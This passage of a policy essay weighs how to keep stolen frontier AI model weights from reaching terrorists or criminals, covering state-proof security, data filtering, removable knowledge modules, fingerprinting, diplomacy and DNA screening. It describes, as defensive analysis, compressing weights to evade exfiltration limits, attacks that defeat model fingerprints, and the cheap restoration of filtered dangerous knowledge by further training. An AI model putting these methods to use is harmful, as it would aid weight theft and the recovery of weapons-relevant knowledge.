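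This is a reasonable position for hacking, where free models are only months behind and gangs can already use them. It is harder to defend for biological weapons, because one successful attack could kill a great many people and a few extra months of access could matter. It also depends on how well a foreign government will guard what it stole, which the developer cannot check or influence. None of the policies in the table makes this argument explicitly. Anthropic's reasons for leaving out states in 2025 would have been stronger if it had argued, with evidence, that states rarely lose what they steal, instead of considering only what the states themselves would do.

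### The case for basing security on the consequences

The alternative is to base a model's protection on how bad it would be to lose control of it, whoever the likely user is. Anthropic's June recommendations come close to this. They would require a security program "scaled to the consequences of compromise", and the company argues that safeguards on a released model are not enough if a thief can take a copy. The recommendations mention sophisticated state actors but set no security level.

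A developer that bases security on the harm a stolen model could do doesn't need to predict who will end up with the copy. Banks and laboratories often work this way. A laboratory locks up a deadly virus because of what the virus could do, without first deciding whether a burglar would use it or sell it.

The principle falls short because the consequences of a theft can't alone determine how much to spend on preventing it. A theft that could be disastrous but is very unlikely to harm anyone may deserve less money than a smaller, likelier danger. Taken literally, the principle would also require security that can stop states for every model that could help with a weapon, even one that adds almost nothing to what anyone can already download. A workable version would consider how much harm the stolen copy could add, for how long and with what probability. The developer would then have to ask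 whether a state would pass the copy on, a question it can leave out under a policy that matches attackers to users.

Anthropic's policy allows the company to leave the most capable states out of its defences against known weapons. But under its legal recommendations, a government agency could ask why, and the company would have to answer in terms of the consequences of a theft by anyone. The recommendations would also require outside evaluators with access to less restricted models to guard them to a similar standard. Anthropic evidently accepts that a copy can be dangerous in the hands of an organisation that means no harm.

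### Is protection against states possible, and at what price?

Many people in the industry would agree that state-proof security is desirable but doubt that a company can achieve it. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because it thought it might be unable to meet its own higher security requirements alone, according to an unofficial copy of its announcement. The announcement cited RAND's view that robust protection against states was "currently not possible".

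RAND's judgement was about SL5, whereas Anthropic currently recommends roughly SL4 for the industry. RAND did not call SL4 impossible, so its judgement is a good argument against promising to stop every attack by China but a weak one against trying to stop ordinary operations by intelligence agencies.

According to RAND, defending against the strongest attackers would require new hardware that lets customers use a model without exposing its weights, in addition to the data limits and isolated networks described earlier. Banks already protect their cryptographic keys with similar hardware, but a key is tiny, and running a frontier model requires many powerful chips to work on the weights at once. The new hardware still requires research, so money alone may not make it available quickly.

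By April 2026, Anthropic had launched the ambitious security research projects promised in its plans, according to Anthropic (2026). Mowshowitz doubts that the company's planned measures for automated research, which include these projects, would be enough even if it completed them all.

There is little public information about cost. For ASL-3, Anthropic expected to need 5% to 10% of its employees in security and related work, and had 5.2% in May 2025. It also introduced more than 100 new controls. Suppose a company with 4,000 employees raised that share from 5% to 10%, and each additional person cost $500,000 a year, including equipment. The extra staff would cost $100 million a year. In the previous section's example, cutting the chance of a state theft from 50% to 10% prevented about $100 million of expected damage if onward transfer had a 5% chance, but $10 million if it had a 0.5% chance.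 With these invented figures, preventing misuse by gangs might just about justify the extra staff on its own in the first case, but clearly would not in the second.

The calculation leaves out lost time, which is probably the largest cost. Researchers get less done when they need a second person's approval or have to work on an isolated network. The calculation also leaves out large benefits. The same staff would protect all the company's models, keep its research from competitors and make it harder for a rival state to catch up. A developer that needs SL4 for those reasons gets protection against onward transfer at no extra cost.

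Lost time is a problem mainly because developers compete. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

A developer that cannot afford to defend a model could delay or delete it instead of accepting the risk. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic promised that if a model needed ASL-3 security, it would not train others as capable until that security was in place, and that it would delete the model's weights if no lesser measure was enough. The current policy promises a delay only if Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Otherwise Anthropic can proceed with security that falls short of its own recommendation,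 provided that it explains its reasoning. A law that bound all the leading developers in one country would remove much of the competitive argument against delay there, but not the argument about foreign competitors.

A developer can also make theft harder for states without being able to stop all of them. Anthropic says it expects its limits on outgoing data to eventually be low enough that copying the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had taken over much of its network. That would hinder criminal gangs, foreign spy agencies, and employees with legitimate access, the kind of insider the 2025 standard left out.

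## What else could break the chain between state theft and non-state misuse?

A developer that cannot stop every state from stealing its model could still make a stolen copy less dangerous or easier to recognise. Governments could press the thief not to share its copy, and other companies could make the copy harder to use. Most of these measures would cost less than security that stops states, but many depend on people the developer doesn't control, including the thief.

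### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A thief who removes a model's refusals can use the knowledge they hid, because it is still in the weights. Developers can also try to remove knowledge of a subject from a finished model, which is called unlearning. But a few hundred steps of further training, each adjusting the weights once on a batch of text, usually bring the knowledge back. Filtering the subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, is harder to undo.

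O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They drew up a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on subjects related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training text. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but scored no better than chance on the harder of two tests of weapons-related biology.

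The team then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models protected by methods applied after training. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable text could undo the filtering for less than $100.

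O'Brien and colleagues think finding suitable text would be the harder part. The fairly harmless research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That expense might stop a small terrorist cell, but a government weapons laboratory would probably already have suitable text.

Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered questions about the relevant research well when the team gave them a summary of it. Adding a second defence, which scrambles a model's handling of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied documents. Someone who can find the right document needs the model less, though the model could still help them understand and apply it.

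Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's own test. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The researchers did not test how easily further training would restore the lost accuracy.

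Later work has made removed knowledge harder to restore, though it was easy to restore before. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical text, then interrupted training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. A model with about a billion parameters needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but it still amounts to only about sixteen books. The advantage was larger in bigger models, so it might be larger still in frontier models, but nobody has published such a test on one.

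Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences instead of text. Restoring the lost ability in their largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size. If it scales in proportion to size, undoing the same filtering in a trillion-parameter model would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000, which a well-funded group could pay.

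### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering has a commercial drawback, because vaccine researchers want some of the same knowledge as terrorists. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method called GRAM, developed with the research company AE Studio, that could let a developer provide this knowledge to researchers while withholding it from other users. GRAM adds a separate group of artificial neurons, called a module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology texts, only the virology module learns, so deleting that module afterwards removes most of what the model learned from them. In experiments on models with up to 5 billion parameters, GRAM worked about as well as filtering, including against attempts to train the knowledge back in.

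Sensitive documents don't all need correct labels for this to work. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that, in a similar method, unlabelled documents on the sensitive subject still changed mainly the removable part of the model.

A thief who stole the complete model would also get the modules. But the developer could serve most customers from copies without the virology module and keep the complete version on one small, isolated system for vetted laboratories. The developer would then need state-proof security only for that system, rather than for every data centre that runs the model. Of the measures here, this seems the most promising substitute for protecting the whole company against states.

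Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model, though, and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Hacking is an obvious candidate because it relies on ordinary programming skill. The GRAM experiments included a cybersecurity module, but they measured how well the models predicted text, which is weak evidence about whether the models could break into a network.

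Filtering hazardous material out of training data protects best against an accidental leak to people with little expertise. It protects less well against deliberate transfer, because the state could restore the missing knowledge first. A state might also restore it for its own weapons programme and then lose that copy. Companies have begun to filter. OpenAI says it removed hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of its 2025 open-weight model (Fortune, 2025).

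### Noticing the theft and recognising the copy

A developer that knows a state has stolen its model can warn the people most at risk. The theft is usually easiest to notice while the file is being copied out, which is one reason to limit how fast data can leave. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief can weaken this defence by compressing the file first. If the two-terabyte model in the earlier example were compressed to a tenth of its size, a thief could copy it out in just over two days instead of 23.

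If a copy turns up later, a fingerprint could show whose model it is. The developer trains the model to give particular answers to secret questions, as with the passphrase described earlier, then asks the suspect model those questions. The hard part is making the fingerprint survive the thief's changes to the weights.

Several fingerprint designs survive ordinary changes to a model. *iSeal* (2025) reports that its encrypted fingerprint lasted about as well as an earlier method's after further training on a public dataset. The fingerprint in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads the owner's signature over many answers, so the developer can still reconstruct the signature if some of those answers fail. It survived further training, rounding of the weights and merging with another model.

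Someone trying to hide a theft would do more than that. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks designed for the specific weaknesses of ten recent fingerprinting schemes, which completely defeated all ten while keeping the models useful. The newer scheme in *From Bits to Beliefs* may do better, but the changes it survived are mostly ones an honest user might make.

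These attacks matter most when investigators can only query a model that someone else is running. If police seized a gang's server, the developer could compare the model's weights directly with its own, and the two sets would still be very similar after ordinary further training. If the gang kept its server hidden, investigators could neither query the model nor compare its weights.

A fingerprint match would identify the developer but not the thief. But if intelligence agencies knew that only one state had stolen the model, a copy found with a gang would point strongly to that state. The developer could also put a different fingerprint in the copy at each data centre, which might show where the theft happened. Fingerprints could make threats against the thief more credible, though they cannot stop a transfer.

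*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests another use for hidden triggers. Companies could announce that their weights contain backdoors, whether or not they do, so that a thief would worry about relying on the model. This might deter an army more than a criminal gang, which could test the attack code before using it. A real backdoor could also endanger the developer's own customers if someone discovered the trigger.

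### Warning the thief

The victim's government could privately warn the thief state that it knows about the theft and will hold that state responsible for any attack terrorists or criminals carry out with the stolen model. The warning would have to cover leaks and sales as well as gifts. Otherwise the state could blame a rogue official, and it would have no extra reason to guard the model.

Such a warning might reveal how the government learned of the theft. It could also encourage a state that discovers a leak to hide it, when reporting it promptly would help everyone else prepare. Promising milder treatment to states that report leaks quickly would reduce that incentive.

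The harder problem is making the threat of punishment credible. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, President George W. Bush said the United States would hold it fully accountable for any transfer of nuclear weapons or material to other states or to non-state groups. American officials later accused North Korea of helping Syria build a nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. The United States still took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2008, as part of negotiations over its nuclear programme. If a government can overlook help with a reactor, a state that stole an AI model might reasonably doubt that it would be punished much if the model leaked and a gang used it to rob banks.

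The threat would be more believable for a biological attack that killed thousands, as the argument about nuclear terrorism suggests. But even a frightened government can't prevent every leak, and an official who secretly sells a copy may not expect anyone to trace it.

### A rule against passing models on

Hendrycks, Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (who then ran the data company Scale AI) oppose trying to make AI companies secure against superpowers. They think it could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. They say that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They would instead protect weights against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, and rely on states' shared interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists. They consider public release of a model that could help build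 weapons of mass destruction potentially far worse than its theft by a rival superpower.

This comparison understates the danger of theft if the superpower then loses its copy. The Nunn–Lugar programme suggests a remedy. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States used it to pay for securing nuclear and chemical materials in Russia, because a leak would have endangered Americans too. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example to argue for urging China to safeguard its AI chips, but the same reasoning applies to a stolen model. The victim would benefit if the thief guarded its copy well, although it would be strange for the victim to advise the thief on how to do so.

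The closest existing rule is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which forbids states from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that attempt to get or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Chatham House explains that the Council made the rule binding on every state by declaring the spread of such weapons a threat to international peace. States must also pass and enforce laws against such support and take other effective measures to stop the weapons spreading, according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

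A state that gave a stolen model to a group trying to make a biological weapon would probably violate the existing resolution, but one that gave it to a ransomware gang would not. It is less clear whether a state would violate the resolution by giving the model to an armed group that had shown no interest in such weapons at the time but used it to design one a year later.

A similar rule for AI could forbid states from giving dangerous models to non-state groups and require them to secure any they hold. The second duty would matter more, because a ban on giving models away would not prevent leaks or secret sales. If the rule covered every dangerous model a state held, including stolen ones, a state that had stolen a model could accept the rule without admitting the theft. But nobody could easily check whether that state was complying, and the United States, China and Russia could each veto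 any Security Council action against themselves.

A ban on publishing dangerous models would be easier to verify, because anyone could download a published model and test it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement not to release the weights of any model with the abilities of an expert virologist. Such an agreement would help with openly released models derived from a stolen one, but only after the first copies were public.

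The United States and China have not agreed on any of this. Their September 2026 summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but that neither side explained how this would work. The two countries did agree in September on a channel for AI incidents, which could still carry a warning about a stolen or leaked model if a government were willing to admit losing one.

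### Checking who rents chips and orders DNA

A recipient without its own hardware has to rent some, so cloud companies could verify customers' identities before renting them powerful chips. This would deter amateurs, but a gang could use a front company or a foreign supplier. The cloud company also might not be able to see which model a customer was running.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose tracking sales of advanced chips and making the chips report their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. This would help keep large numbers of chips away from hostile groups. It would do less to stop a group from running one stolen model, which might need only a single legally bought server.

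Orders for synthetic DNA are a better place to intervene. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order pieces of DNA from a specialist company. The company can compare the order with known dangerous sequences, check the customer and refuse the order. These checks work whether the customer used a stolen model, a free one or none at all, so they stay useful after free models become as capable as stolen ones.

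A determined buyer could find a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders, split the order between several suppliers, or make the DNA with a laboratory machine. The buyer might learn some of these tricks from a good model. Screening also doesn't protect against chemical weapons or pathogens grown from natural samples. But it is still one of the few defences that make the theft matter less, and a government can require it without the thief's cooperation.

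### Repairing software before the copy spreads

Defenders have one large advantage against hacking because the developer still has the original model. While the thief is setting up its copy, the developer can use the original to search important software for flaws, as Anthropic's selected partners did with Mythos Preview. If a gang gets the model four months after the theft, defenders who started at once will have had four months to find and fix the flaws the gang is most likely to exploit.

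Even after defenders find and fix flaws, users may be slow to install the updates, as many of WannaCry's victims were, and publishing a fix can help attackers, as the Firefox experiment showed. Two searches with the same model may also find different flaws, so a stolen copy would stay useful for hacking even after defenders had fixed every flaw they found.

For most crimes, though, a delay may be enough. Security strong enough to stop state theft also only delays criminals, because free models reach the same level of ability within months. Fixing software flaws faster could therefore replace much of the protection such security would give against ordinary hackers, but not its protection against biological weapons, because software patches can't stop those.

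### Could several weak measures do the work of one strong one?

In the earlier example, better security against states cut the indirect route's chance of succeeding from 2.5% to 0.5%. A warning that halved the chance of onward transfer would cut it only from 2.5% to 1.25%.

But suppose the developer had also removed enough knowledge to halve the harm a recipient could do, and DNA screening halved it again. Expected harm from the indirect route would fall to an eighth of its original level, compared with a fifth for the better security. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how three measures could together do more than one much stronger measure, if they don't all fail in the same cases.

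A group with a skilled microbiologist and a state sponsor is the most likely to succeed with a biological weapon. It is also the most likely to restore knowledge missing from the model, find a supplier that doesn't screen orders and ignore the threat of punishment. Against such a group, no measure available in December 2026 can dependably replace stopping the theft. Keeping the most dangerous knowledge in a small, separately guarded module might eventually do so, if it works in frontier models.
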